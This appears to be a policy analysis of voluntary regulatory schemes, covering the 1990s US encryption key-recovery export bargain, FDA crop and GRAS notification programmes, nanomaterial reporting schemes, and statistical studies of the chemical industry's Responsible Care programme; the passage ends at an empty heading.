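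Critics doubted that criminals would use a system that the government had announced it could decrypt. They also worried that someone might steal the stored keys, and saw little reason to buy a special chip when ordinary software could increasingly do the job. Many distrusted a secret cipher designed by the NSA. NIST responded by asking outside experts to examine the cipher, and their interim report of July 1993 was favourable, according to EPIC, a privacy group. But in 1994 Blaze, then at AT&T's own research laboratory, found that users could keep the strong encryption while defeating the government's access to it.

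The purchase won over AT&T but not its customers. People who want privacy are less likely to buy a telephone if the government holds a key to it, whereas a cautious doctor is more likely to prescribe a drug that has passed review. In the joining condition, the benefit from gatekeepers and reputation was positive only for a firm that sold mainly to the government, and probably negative for most others. The FBI recognised that people might prefer other products, and *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of the policy, reports that the bureau argued for banning cryptography that didn't meet its requirements. Congress never passed such a ban, so buyers could ignore Clipper at no legal risk.

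### The export bargain of 1996

The Clinton administration then turned to exports, where it did have legal power. On 1 October 1996, Vice President Al Gore offered software and hardware companies a deal, set out in BIS's *Statement of the Vice President* (1996). (BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the Commerce Department's export control office, then called the Bureau of Export Administration.) For two years, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they committed to building "key recovery" into future products. Key recovery meant that a trusted party, sometimes within the customer's own organisation, could recover a key for the customer or the police.

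At the end of 1996 the government moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) set out the new rules, which combined voluntary and compulsory elements.

| What a company wanted to do | What it had to do first |
|---|---|
| Sell encryption of any strength inside the US | Nothing |
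| Export mass-market software with 40-bit keys | Pass a one-time review, in as little as seven days |
| Export products with 56-bit keys and no key recovery | Pass a one-time review, file a plan for developing key recovery, and show progress every six months |
| Export key-recovery products of any strength | Pass a one-time review and normally name an approved holder for the keys |
| Export most other encryption | Apply for a licence, which officials decided case by case |

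Canada was exempt, and the bureau barred some countries from the easier routes. A company could refuse to work on key recovery, but it then lost the easy route for 56-bit exports. Review was mandatory for anyone who wanted to sell strong encryption abroad.

Many companies took the offer. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*, a report on 1997, counts 40 companies that had filed plans, including some of the country's largest software and hardware makers. The bureau had approved 32 plans and rejected none. But only eight companies had submitted a key-recovery product for review, and the bureau had cleared four products. At least 80% of the companies that had filed plans had therefore not yet submitted any product they had promised to build.

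Those firms still had about a year left, so the figures don't prove bad faith. But industry had told the Commerce Department early in 1997 that nobody wanted to buy key recovery. Suppose, as an invented example, that a firm in that position earns $20 million every six months from 56-bit exports, or $80 million over the two years. A key-recovery product would cost $30 million to develop and bring in $2 million. If officials check progress strictly, the firm builds the product and comes out $52 million ahead. If they accept a plan and a few signs of effort, it does as little as possible and keeps nearly all of the $80 million. It files a plan in both cases, so the number of plans is a poor guide to how many products will follow.

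The bureau said it would judge plans by companies' good-faith efforts, such as the scale of their research and how soon they would name someone to hold the keys. Its reports on 1997 and 1998 mention no company that lost its permission for missing a milestone.

Some companies did deliver products. In FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle*, a lawyer describes a client's system with two layers of encryption. The client held the key to the strong outer layer and would remove that layer on lawful request, leaving the government to break the weaker 40-bit layer underneath. The client never had to hand over its key, which suggests officials were willing to accept limited forms of access.

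### Why the bargain ended

The administration dropped the requirement for a plan before the two years were up. In September 1998 Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products without any commitment to key recovery, and the new rules took effect at the end of the year. According to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*, companies could also export stronger encryption, with or without key recovery, to certain groups of customers, including American companies' foreign subsidiaries, insurers and health organisations. Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reports that in September 1999 the government announced that companies could export products with keys of any length to most users outside countries it accused of supporting terrorism. Companies only had to submit the product for a technical review first, so those that had built key recovery had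 spent money on a condition that no longer applied.

The government had relied on its control of a market that US firms wanted to reach, and that control was weakening. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*, its report on 1998, cites a survey that found 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries in 1997, compared with 963 from the United States. Foreign customers who disliked key recovery could often buy elsewhere. The bureau argued that American products were generally better and that their lead was not seriously at risk. But it admitted that few customers assessed the quality of a product's encryption before buying, and that some foreign firms used the American controls as a selling point.

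American firms could also avoid the bargain by applying for ordinary licences. In the 1998 fiscal year, the bureau approved 1,575 of 1,753 applications for encryption exports (90%), denied 13 and returned the other 165 without a decision. The low number of denials may be misleading, because firms had little reason to apply for exports they expected the bureau to refuse. Even so, a company with an acceptable customer had a reasonable chance of making the sale without promising key recovery.

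The courts added to the pressure. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, argued that the licensing rules violated his right to free speech. A federal court in California ruled in August 1997 that parts of the rules were unconstitutional, and an appeals panel agreed in May 1999. The appeals court later withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but by then the government had announced that it would relax the rules. Government lawyers had known since a 1978 Justice Department memorandum that the free speech argument might succeed.

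It is hard to say how much each of these causes contributed. Several bills on encryption exports came before Congress in 1997 and 1998, but none reached a vote in the full House or Senate, so no law forced the change. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes a conflict between businesses and consumers who wanted strong encryption and an administration that wanted to preserve police access. Companies had also begun to promote other "recoverable" products, such as network equipment that let a customer's own staff recover messages. The bureau said these advanced the interests of law enforcement, which may have made it easier to abandon the original plan.

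The commitment to key recovery lapsed, but the government still reviews some encryption products before export. Under current Commerce Department rules, exporters classify most ordinary encryption products themselves and need no individual licence, though some must file a yearly report. For more sensitive products, such as certain network equipment and specialised components, exporters must submit technical details to the department and usually wait 30 days before exporting. The government can also apply export law to other kinds of software, and did so to an AI model in June 2026.

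## Counts of who took part: new foods, food ingredients and nanomaterials

The Commerce Department knew how many companies had filed key-recovery plans because a company had to file one to use the easier export route. Agencies that run purely voluntary schemes also keep registers, but these omit firms that did not take part. US regulators have run such schemes for genetically engineered crops, food ingredients and nanomaterials, and Britain ran one for nanomaterials. Crop developers seem to have cooperated most and nanomaterial firms least.

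### Consultation on engineered crops

Genetic engineering usually makes a plant produce something new, such as a protein that kills insects. In 1992 the FDA set out how it would treat food from such plants. If the new substance is not "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), the developer needs the FDA's approval before selling the food. If the developer presumes that the substance is GRAS, the FDA only encourages a consultation. A guide from the American Seed Trade Association, ASTA (2026), and a description by the FDA give the main steps:

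1. The developer works through the FDA's decision trees, which cover the food's composition and safety.
2. It consults the FDA before commercial release to settle any questions about safety, nutrition, labelling or legal status.
3. It sends the FDA a summary of its own scientific and regulatory assessment.
4. The FDA evaluates the summary and replies by letter.

The FDA then adds the case to a public register, *Final Biotechnology Consultations*, which lists the crop, its new trait and a file number. ASTA does not expect the agency to review a submission exhaustively, so a completed consultation means only that the FDA has looked at the developer's account of its own evidence.

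The FDA had completed 184 consultations since 1995, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Encourages Participation in Voluntary Plant Biotechnology Consultation Program and Revises Guidance* (2019). That is fewer than eight a year. It is hard to tell from the register whether these consultations cover nearly every engineered crop on the market, because it lists finished consultations rather than crops on sale. Developers may have abandoned some of the listed crops, and a crop whose developer never consulted the FDA would not appear.

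The indirect evidence suggests high participation. When the FDA proposed a compulsory system in 2001, it recommended that developers "continue the practice of consulting", as if most already did. The agency also says in *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* that it "anticipates" that any developer who commercialises an engineered or genome-edited plant will take part. It would be odd for the agency to write this if it knew that many developers stayed away, but it may also be optimistic about its own programme. A better test would be to compare the FDA's register with the engineered crops that the Department of Agriculture has cleared for planting.

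The 2001 proposal, *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods*, would have required developers to send the FDA their data at least 120 days before marketing. In a letter that March, the FDA (2001) explained that under the proposal it would announce each notice on receipt instead of at the end of its evaluation. This would have left a public record of developers that dropped out before the evaluation ended, which the voluntary register does not provide.

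Groups with different interests welcomed the proposal. Food retailers backed it in the Food Marketing Institute's *Proposed Pre-Market Notification Regulation for Bioengineered Foods* (2001). The president of the Biotechnology Industry Organization, which represented developers, said in a statement carried by Just Food that it would help maintain consumer confidence. Consumers Union (2001), the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, called it "a very positive step".

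Even so, the FDA still described the rule as a proposal after the comment period ended in April 2001, and consultation remains voluntary. If most developers were already consulting, a legal duty to do so would have added little burden, which may explain why their trade body supported it, and the FDA would have had little reason to hurry.

### Why crop developers might consult

Existing law gives developers one reason to consult the FDA. A developer that wrongly presumes its new protein is GRAS is selling an unapproved food additive, and a consultation makes that mistake less likely. But makers of food ingredients face the same law and agency, and many of them don't notify the FDA, so legal risk can't fully explain why developers consult.

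Grain buyers may also want crops reviewed, because grain from many farms mixes in storage and transport, and a buyer that objected to one variety would struggle to avoid it. The FDA seems to take this problem seriously, since it runs a separate early evaluation for new proteins that might accidentally enter food in small amounts. The retailers supported the 2001 rule because they wanted the FDA to see developers' data, but their support isn't evidence that any of them refused to stock food from a crop that had skipped consultation.

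Foreign approval requirements and the fear of lawsuits could also encourage developers to consult the FDA. A developer whose crop will be exported may have to assemble safety data for other governments anyway, so a summary for the FDA would take little extra work. If a consumer later sued over an allergic reaction, the developer would look worse for having ignored a standing invitation to consult. Both arguments are reasonable, but the register can't be used to test them because most developers face these pressures. A test would need a comparison with crops grown only for the home market, or with developers who have too little money to be worth suing.

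The small number of products probably helped. With fewer than eight consultations a year, FDA staff, seed companies and campaigners could plausibly keep track of every new crop and notice if one had skipped consultation. Consumers Union argued in 2001 that compulsory notice would become more important as other countries developed engineered foods, some perhaps without their own safety assessments. A foreign developer with no relationship with the FDA would have less reason to consult it.

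Genome editing has since made the count harder to interpret. Calyxt went through a full consultation on its gene-edited soybean, which is high in oleic acid. But the FDA (2024) now also holds voluntary "premarket meetings" about genome-edited plants and lists these meetings in a separate inventory. It still encourages consultations for foods more likely to raise safety questions. Some developers who approach the agency will therefore never appear in the register of consultations.

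### Food ingredients that makers can clear themselves

Since 1958, US law has required the FDA's approval for new food additives but exempted substances that are "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). The exemption was meant for familiar ingredients, but companies now use it for new ones too. GRAS substances must meet the same safety standard as additives, a reasonable certainty of no harm. The evidence must also be public, and qualified experts must generally accept it. A company can decide for itself that its ingredient meets these requirements, without telling anyone.

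A maker that wants the FDA's view can send a GRAS notice. The agency then has 180 days to respond and can extend this once by 90 days. It may reply that it has no questions, or that the notice doesn't give a sufficient basis for the maker's conclusion. The maker can also ask the FDA to stop evaluating the notice. The maker may sell the ingredient throughout, so taking part doesn't delay sales.

The FDA had filed more than 1,200 GRAS notices for human food by March 2025, according to *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply* (Henderson, 2026). The agency says it doesn't know how many substances companies sell without notice, but it cites a 2011 estimate of about 1,000. These figures imply that companies notified the FDA of about 55% of the substances (1,200 of 2,200).

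That percentage is very rough, because the two counts are 14 years apart and a substance can be the subject of more than one notice. If the number of unnotified substances had grown to 3,000 by 2025, the share would be 29%.

Some notices ended before the FDA reached a view. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 231 of 1,215 resolved notices (19%) ended in a letter stating that the FDA had ceased to evaluate them. The rate was about 17% for human food and 37% for animal food. These figures don't show how many firms withdrew because the FDA had found a problem, or how many later submitted a better notice. Withdrawal currently has no legal consequences, so a firm that expects an unfavorable answer can stop the review and keep selling the substance. If every withdrawn notice for human food concerned a substance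 still on the market, the FDA would have completed an evaluation for about 45% of the 2,200.

Makers have several reasons not to notify the FDA. A notice takes time and money to prepare, and the agency publishes its contents, which competitors can read. A finding of insufficient basis could also draw attention to an ingredient that the FDA might otherwise not have examined. But a "no questions" letter may reassure food companies that buy the ingredient, which would help explain why makers sent more than 1,200 notices that no law required.

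The FDA has found problems with some products that companies sold as GRAS, including caffeinated alcoholic drinks, foods with delta-8 THC (an intoxicating compound related to the main one in cannabis) and dinnerware made from areca palm leaves. In such cases, it learned of the risk after the product was already on sale. These examples don't show that ingredients sold without notifying the FDA are generally dangerous, since the agency naturally cites the harmful ones.

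### The proposed duty to notify

In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA to explore stopping companies from selling GRAS substances without notifying the agency. The FDA sent a draft rule to the White House budget office on 1 December, as the National Law Review's *Proposed Rule Expected to Restrict the Use of Food Ingredients* (2025) reported. It published the proposal, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), on 11 August 2026 and will take comments until 9 December. If the FDA adopts the proposal unchanged, companies will have to comply about 20 months after the final rule is published.

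The rule would require notice unless one of seven exceptions applies, such as when the FDA has already sent a "no questions" letter for the same use. For ingredients already on sale, companies would have a year to send a shorter submission without the underlying safety data. If the FDA stopped evaluating a notice, that notice would no longer count.

This would be compulsory notification rather than licensing. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, points out that companies could still sell a GRAS substance before notifying the FDA and while the agency considered the notice. A company that never sent a notice would face no automatic penalty. The FDA would only take the omission into account when choosing which substances to investigate.

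Ronholm (2026) criticises this weak enforcement in *A Regulatory Mirage*, an analysis for Consumer Reports. He has also said that the rule would not apply to chemicals already in food, but this overstates the gap, since makers would have to send at least the shorter submission for many of them. His concern that the FDA lacks the staff for the extra work is more convincing. Gibson Dunn notes that the agency gave no estimate of the staff it would need, and Beveridge & Diamond, in *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026), notes that the FDA had long opposed compulsory notice because of the resources required.

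The FDA estimates in its economic analysis, also titled *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, that the costs would total about $10.5 million a year over ten years, which is small for the food industry. But it expects each affected small firm to pay between $7,800 and $53,100, more than 3% of annual revenue. If these estimates are roughly right, cost alone could explain why many small makers don't volunteer.

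The rule may not survive in its present form. Arnall Golden Gregory expects a serious legal challenge (*Self-GRAS No More?*, 2026), and others have questioned whether the FDA has the authority to demand notices. The Health Department has asked Congress to legislate, but no bill has support from both parties. If the rule does take effect, the FDA will publish a list of the shorter submissions, which should show much more clearly how many substances companies had been selling without notifying the agency.

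### Britain's nanomaterials scheme

Nanomaterials are substances engineered at the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre), where chemicals can behave differently than they do at larger scales. In September 2006 Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) asked companies and researchers to report what they knew about the properties and toxicity of the nanomaterials they worked with. The department planned from the start to run the scheme for two years, according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*. The scheme was not strictly a pre-release review, since firms could report materials already on sale and did not have to wait for an answer.

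Few companies reported to Defra's voluntary scheme. *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007) recorded that Defra had six submissions by April 2007 and told the industry that it expected more soon. Defra had nine by that December and received no more in the following months. Technology Law Source (2008) reported that officials wanted to explain the scheme's aims and data requirements more clearly. Defra also helped to fund a telephone survey to learn more about the companies, according to *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008).

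The scheme received eleven submissions in total, nine from industry and two from academia, far fewer than the 37 replies to Defra's consultation on its design. It expired on schedule in September 2008. CSEP Library (2009) noted that Defra had not published a final review by January 2009.

### The American programme

The EPA opened its voluntary Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008, partly to learn about nanoscale materials that companies did not have to report. The Toxic Substances Control Act already required companies to notify the agency before they made or imported a new chemical, but the EPA did not count a nanoscale version of an existing chemical as new if it had the same molecular identity. Companies therefore had to notify the EPA of most carbon nanotubes but not of nanoscale versions of many existing chemicals.

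The EPA's program had two parts. In the Basic Program, companies were to send existing information within six months. In the In-Depth Program, they would work with the agency to plan and pay for new tests. The EPA wrote to, called or met more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations.

The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) records that 16 companies and associations had reported 91 materials by the July deadline. By 8 December, 29 had reported 123 materials, and seven more companies had promised to report. If the EPA had approached all 29, about 18% of those it approached took part. Only four companies joined the In-Depth Program, and the EPA concluded that most firms were "not inclined to voluntarily test" their materials.

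The reports also had large gaps. Most described a material's properties and uses, but very few included studies of its toxicity or what happened to it in the environment. The EPA wasn't sure that participants had reported all their materials. Companies also claimed confidentiality for much of what they sent, which the Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* criticised. The EPA still called the programme successful, because in under a year it had learned things it would not otherwise have known.

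The agency planned to continue until January 2010 but was already considering compulsory powers to fill the remaining gaps. Canada was preparing a mandatory survey of nanomaterials, and the European Commission had decided that its general law on chemicals covered them. Australia, by contrast, issued another voluntary call for information.

### Why nanomaterial firms stayed away

The nanomaterial schemes offered firms little in return for their data. There is no sign that buyers asked for proof of participation, and neither government promised lighter treatment to firms that joined. In the joining condition, a firm gains if its participation makes a binding rule less likely. But both governments said they would use the data to help decide what controls were needed, so a firm that reported a worrying result might have made a binding rule more likely.

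Taking part could also reveal that a firm had not complied with existing law. The EPA used the reports to identify several companies that should have filed compulsory notices for their nanotubes and similar materials. A cautious company lawyer might have seen this as a reason not to report.

Concern about trade secrets probably deterred others. The EPA said it had learned from other countries' experience that voluntary reporting needs confidentiality, outreach and deadlines. Its programme attracted more participants than Britain's, but the American industry was presumably larger, so the totals don't show that the design worked better. The deadline had no obvious effect either, since 13 of the 29 participants reported after it had passed.

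Visibility may explain part of the difference between nanomaterials and crops. An outsider can usually find out that a company is selling a new engineered crop, but can't see nanoparticles in a coating or a sunscreen. A firm that didn't report them ran little risk of being noticed.

### Percentages without a reliable total

The EPA's attempt to estimate coverage shows how much a percentage can depend on what is counted. It found no complete list of nanomaterials, so it combined its own records with two outside databases, one of materials for sale and one of consumer products. It then looked for existing chemicals that companies probably sold in nanoscale form. It counted a chemical from the first database only if suppliers offered at least five forms of it, but counted a chemical from the second if it appeared in at least one product.

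This gave 91 chemicals, of which participants had reported 28 (31%). For 13 of those 28, they had reported only research uses, so 15 of the 91 (16%) had a report of commercial production. If research chemicals and those with fewer than five forms also count, participants had reported 34 of 234 (15%). The EPA estimated that participants had reported only about 10% of individual materials, a lower share because a single chemical can come in many sizes and shapes.

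These totals could be wrong in either direction. The databases included foreign suppliers and some products outside the EPA's authority, which would make coverage look too low. They also left out products whose makers didn't advertise their nanomaterials, which would make coverage look too high. Any percentage for engineered crops or food ingredients has the same weakness.

| Scheme | Eligible firms or products | Participation | Lever | Cost to the firm | Fate |
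|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US consultation on engineered crops, policy of 1992 | No complete count of crops on sale | 184 consultations by April 2019; share probably high but unproven | Law on unapproved additives; perhaps buyers and foreign regulators | Preparing a safety summary | Still voluntary; the 2001 proposal never took effect |
| US GRAS notices | Unknown; about 1,000 unnotified substances on a 2011 estimate | Over 1,200 notices by March 2025; very roughly half of substances | Law on unapproved additives; perhaps buyers | Preparing a notice and publishing the evidence | Compulsory notice proposed in August 2026 |
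| British nanomaterials scheme, 2006 to 2008 | Unknown | 9 submissions from industry, 2 from academia | Almost none | Compiling data; risk to trade secrets | Expired on schedule |
| US nanomaterials programme, basic part, from 2008 | Over 150 companies approached; no complete count | 29 companies and associations; 10% to 31% of products, depending on the measure | Possible use of the EPA's legal powers | Compiling data; risk of exposing missed legal duties | Planned to run until January 2010, with compulsory powers under consideration |
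| US nanomaterials programme, in-depth part | As above | 4 companies | As above | Paying for new tests | As above |

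## Statistical comparisons of firms that join and firms that do not

Twenty-nine companies and associations told the EPA about their nanomaterials, but a register of who reported doesn't show whether reporting changed how they handled the materials. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of effect in voluntary pollution schemes, where they can use data that US law requires factories to report. Since 1987 the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory has collected yearly reports from individual factories on their toxic chemical emissions, including factories whose owners belong to no scheme.

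### Separating a scheme's effect from the choice to join

Suppose member plants each emit 100 tonnes in the year before a scheme starts and 80 tonnes a few years later, while non-members go from 60 tonnes to 54. Comparing the two groups at the end makes the scheme look harmful (80 against 54), while looking only at members makes it seem to have cut emissions by 20%. Neither comparison measures the scheme's effect, because members emitted more to begin with and non-members' emissions fell too.

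Panel data, which follow the same plants over several years, allow a better comparison. Members cut their emissions by 20% and non-members by 10%, so the scheme's apparent effect is 10 percentage points. This difference-in-differences estimate assumes that both groups would have cut emissions at the same rate without the scheme, which may be wrong if dirtier plants had more cheap cuts left to make.

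A stricter version, the fixed-effects model, compares each plant only with itself in other years. This removes every lasting difference between plants, known or unknown. But the estimate then depends on the plants that joined or left during the study, and there may be few of them.

In a matched comparison, researchers pair each member with a non-member of similar size, industry and past emissions. They can match only on recorded characteristics, so a firm that joined because its new chief executive cared about pollution may be paired with one whose chief executive didn't.

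Instrumental variables are meant to deal with hidden differences like that one. The researcher looks for something that makes a firm more likely to join but does not otherwise affect the plant being studied. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, give the example of Dow Chemical. If Dow comes under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper or more useful for the whole company, including a plant in Louisiana that is under no such pressure.

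Suppose 60% of plants with a sister plant under pressure belong to the scheme, compared with 20% of other plants, and emissions fall by 10% in the first group and 8% in the second. Dividing the 2-point difference in reductions by the 40-point difference in membership (2 / 0.4) gives an estimated membership effect of 5 percentage points. The method fails if pressure on a New Jersey plant leads Dow to hire better engineers who also improve its Louisiana plant, because the estimate would count their work as an effect of membership.

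### Responsible Care before outside audits

The main American chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. During the 1980s, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%, and a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands. Members had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets. Each year they assessed their own progress and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive.

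In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

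Only 130 of the firms belonged to the scheme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members owned about a third of the plants. Large firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals and firms with well-known names were more likely to belong. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students which companies they recognised. Firms that polluted more than others in their branch were also more likely to belong, unlike the adopters of ISO 14001, which tended to have middling records.

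Members then improved more slowly than non-members, after allowing for size, fame and starting level. In the fixed-effects model the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because so few firms joined or left. King and Lenox therefore warned against concluding that Responsible Care had made its members worse, though they were more confident that it had not improved them.

They also compared the years before and after the scheme began. The figures below follow from their estimates of how much the yearly rate of emissions reduction changed after 1989.

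| Model | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, without fixed effects | 10.8 points faster | 1.7 points faster |
| Firms, fixed effects | 11.9 points faster | 1.1 points faster |
| Plants, without fixed effects | 13.1 points faster | 5.7 points faster |
| Plants, fixed effects | 19.3 points faster | 10.7 points faster |

King and Lenox interpret these results as showing that members improved no faster than before. That is fair for the firm-level results, but at plant level members did improve faster than before, though their pace increased less than that of non-members. The difference between the groups is statistically significant in all four models, so it is the stronger part of their evidence. It is still limited because the data cover only three years before the scheme. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, or run out of easy cuts sooner.

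The table also cannot show that Responsible Care caused the general improvement. King and Lenox suggest that it may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to non-members, but many other things changed in the 1990s.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised King and Lenox's data on plant size. King and Lenox had employee numbers for 1996 and calculated the numbers for most earlier years from a "production ratio" that plants reported to the EPA. A plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80, depending on how it understood the form. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compiled employee numbers from a commercial database and covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their instruments included conditions at a firm's other plants and whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

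A simple regression in their working paper put air pollution per employee about 20% higher at members' plants. With the instruments, the difference shrank to 3% to 5% and was not statistically significant. Most of the raw gap therefore arose because firms that found it harder to cut pollution were more likely to join. Plausible effects ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, though some versions of the model gave a statistically significant increase of 7% to 9%.

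In the version published in 2013, the two economists used a larger sample of 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% and pollution intensity by 15.1%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The earlier draft had found no clear effect, so the estimate probably depends a good deal on the sample and the choice of model. Neither version, nor King and Lenox's separate analysis, found any sign that membership reduced pollution on average.

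The average may hide some variation. In the working paper, the dirtiest plants did somewhat better under the scheme than cleaner ones, perhaps because they had more to learn from other members. But only about 1% of participating plants clearly improved because of the scheme.

### The 33/50 programme and the problem of a falling trend

The EPA's 33/50 programme, which ended in 1995, asked firms to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals by 33% and then by 50%. Studies disagree on whether it worked, even though they use the same public inventory.

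Khanna and Damon found in 1999 that the programme led to significant reductions. Innes and Sam note that a later paper by Vidovic and Khanna disputed this, arguing that the effect disappears once the model accounts for changes over time that affect all firms. For example, if every plant's emissions fall by 6% a year and some firms join a scheme halfway through, those firms will have lower emissions after joining than before, even if the scheme has no effect.

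*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) lists studies on both sides of the dispute from as late as 2012. Much of the pessimistic evidence on 33/50 and Responsible Care comes from a handful of economists, some of whom studied both schemes, so there have been fewer independent tests than the number of negative papers suggests.

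Innes and Sam found that inspections shifted from members to non-members, which complicates any comparison of the two groups. If non-members cut their emissions because inspectors came more often, the programme reduced pollution in a way that makes members look no better than non-members.

### ISO 14001 and outside certification

Responsible Care and 33/50, which had disappointing results, both relied on firms to monitor themselves. So did Sustainable Slopes, a ski industry scheme whose participants also performed no better. ISO 14001 requires an outside auditor, and its record looks better in the review by Vidovic and colleagues. The two studies they consider most systematic, Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006), both found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even though the standard doesn't require firms to publish their audits.

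Other evidence on ISO 14001 is weaker or less favourable. Some early studies relied on questionnaires, so the people who had chosen to adopt the standard probably also judged how well it worked. A 2005 study by King and two colleagues found that certification signalled to outsiders that a firm was working on its management system, but was not associated with lower emissions. In 2009 Russo found that early adopters had lower emissions, which could mean that the standard works better with time or that the keenest firms adopted it first.

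Responsible Care offered a chance to test whether outside audits make the difference, because the association added them to an existing scheme. In 2002 it announced that every member would need independent certification. The industry responded to King and Lenox's findings by pointing to its new management system and to third-party checks on a new security programme (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Auditors visited headquarters and a selection of plants, and members had to renew the certificate every three years.

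Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) published the finished version of the certification study. They compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and instrumental variables for the decision to join. They found no discernible effect on emissions, and the result held under several sets of assumptions.

This casts some doubt on the ISO 14001 findings too, because the association modelled its certification on that standard. Firms usually choose ISO 14001, whereas members of Responsible Care had to accept certification or leave the association. If audits seem to work only when firms volunteer for them, the benefit may come from the kind of firm that volunteers.

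Three other explanations are possible. The auditors checked whether a firm had a system for managing its environmental effects, but a firm with an excellent system can still set modest targets. Members knew from 2002 that audits were coming, so some may have improved before the date the study uses as the start of certification. By 2002 the law also required 75% of the activities in the scheme's original codes, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for a voluntary audit to add.

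King has claimed some success for the change. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that a federal report said his research with Lenox had directly helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The trade association also reports progress. According to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*, more than 150 companies took part in 2023, and injury rates and some emissions fell. But figures for members alone can't show whether the change worked, because toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half during the period King and Lenox studied, when members were doing no better than non-members.

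### Accidents

Responsible Care appears to have a better record on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership improved safety. As an instrument for membership, they used the pressure on firms from pollution rules, which made firms more likely to join but, they argue, did not directly affect accidents at their plants. That assumption is open to question, because equipment installed to control emissions could make a plant safer or more dangerous.

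The same two economists thus found that one scheme made members' pollution worse and their accident record better. The most likely reason is that a firm that learns from other members how to prevent an explosion saves its own workers and equipment, while much of the benefit from lower emissions goes to the neighbours. King and Lenox similarly wrote that sharing good practice works best where the practice is also profitable for the firm that adopts it. In slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the American chemical industry's losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. The accidents they describe involve at least one death or three people in hospital.

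*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and also found no statistically significant effect of certification on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect. Members may also have already learned most of what they could from the scheme.

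### Sanctions and inspection

By the time of King and Lenox's study, the American chemical association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox thought this lack of penalties explained the poor results. They also noted that competition law often limits how far rival firms can punish one another, so a trade association may be unable to impose serious penalties.

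They contrasted this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plant operators check one another's safety. The Institute had twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the Commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. Members therefore knew that a bad report could reach a regulator with the power to close their plants. An earlier study credited the Institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents.

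Sanctions may not explain all of this. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and regulation protected them from much of the competition that chemical makers faced. King and Lenox proposed the need for sanctions as a hypothesis for others to test, and adding audits to Responsible Care tested only the part about monitoring.

Some firms stay in a scheme even without sanctions or private rewards. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* used ten years of data on the chemical industry to test whether firms took part in Responsible Care for benefits that only members received, or to sustain an institution that helped the whole industry. The evidence fitted the second motive better. This counts against the club model of Responsible Care, which assumes the first motive, and helps to explain why large companies tolerated members that did little.

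Voluntary schemes can also help inspectors decide which firms to inspect. In Mexico's Clean Industry Program, a firm that earned a certificate could delay inspections and possible fines. *The Informational Role of Voluntary Certification* found that patterns of certification and compliance across industries matched a model in which the regulator learns from firms' decisions to join which ones need less attention. Such a scheme could be worth running even if it did not change how its members behaved, as long as the regulator had the power to inspect all other firms.

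### How far the findings apply to review before release

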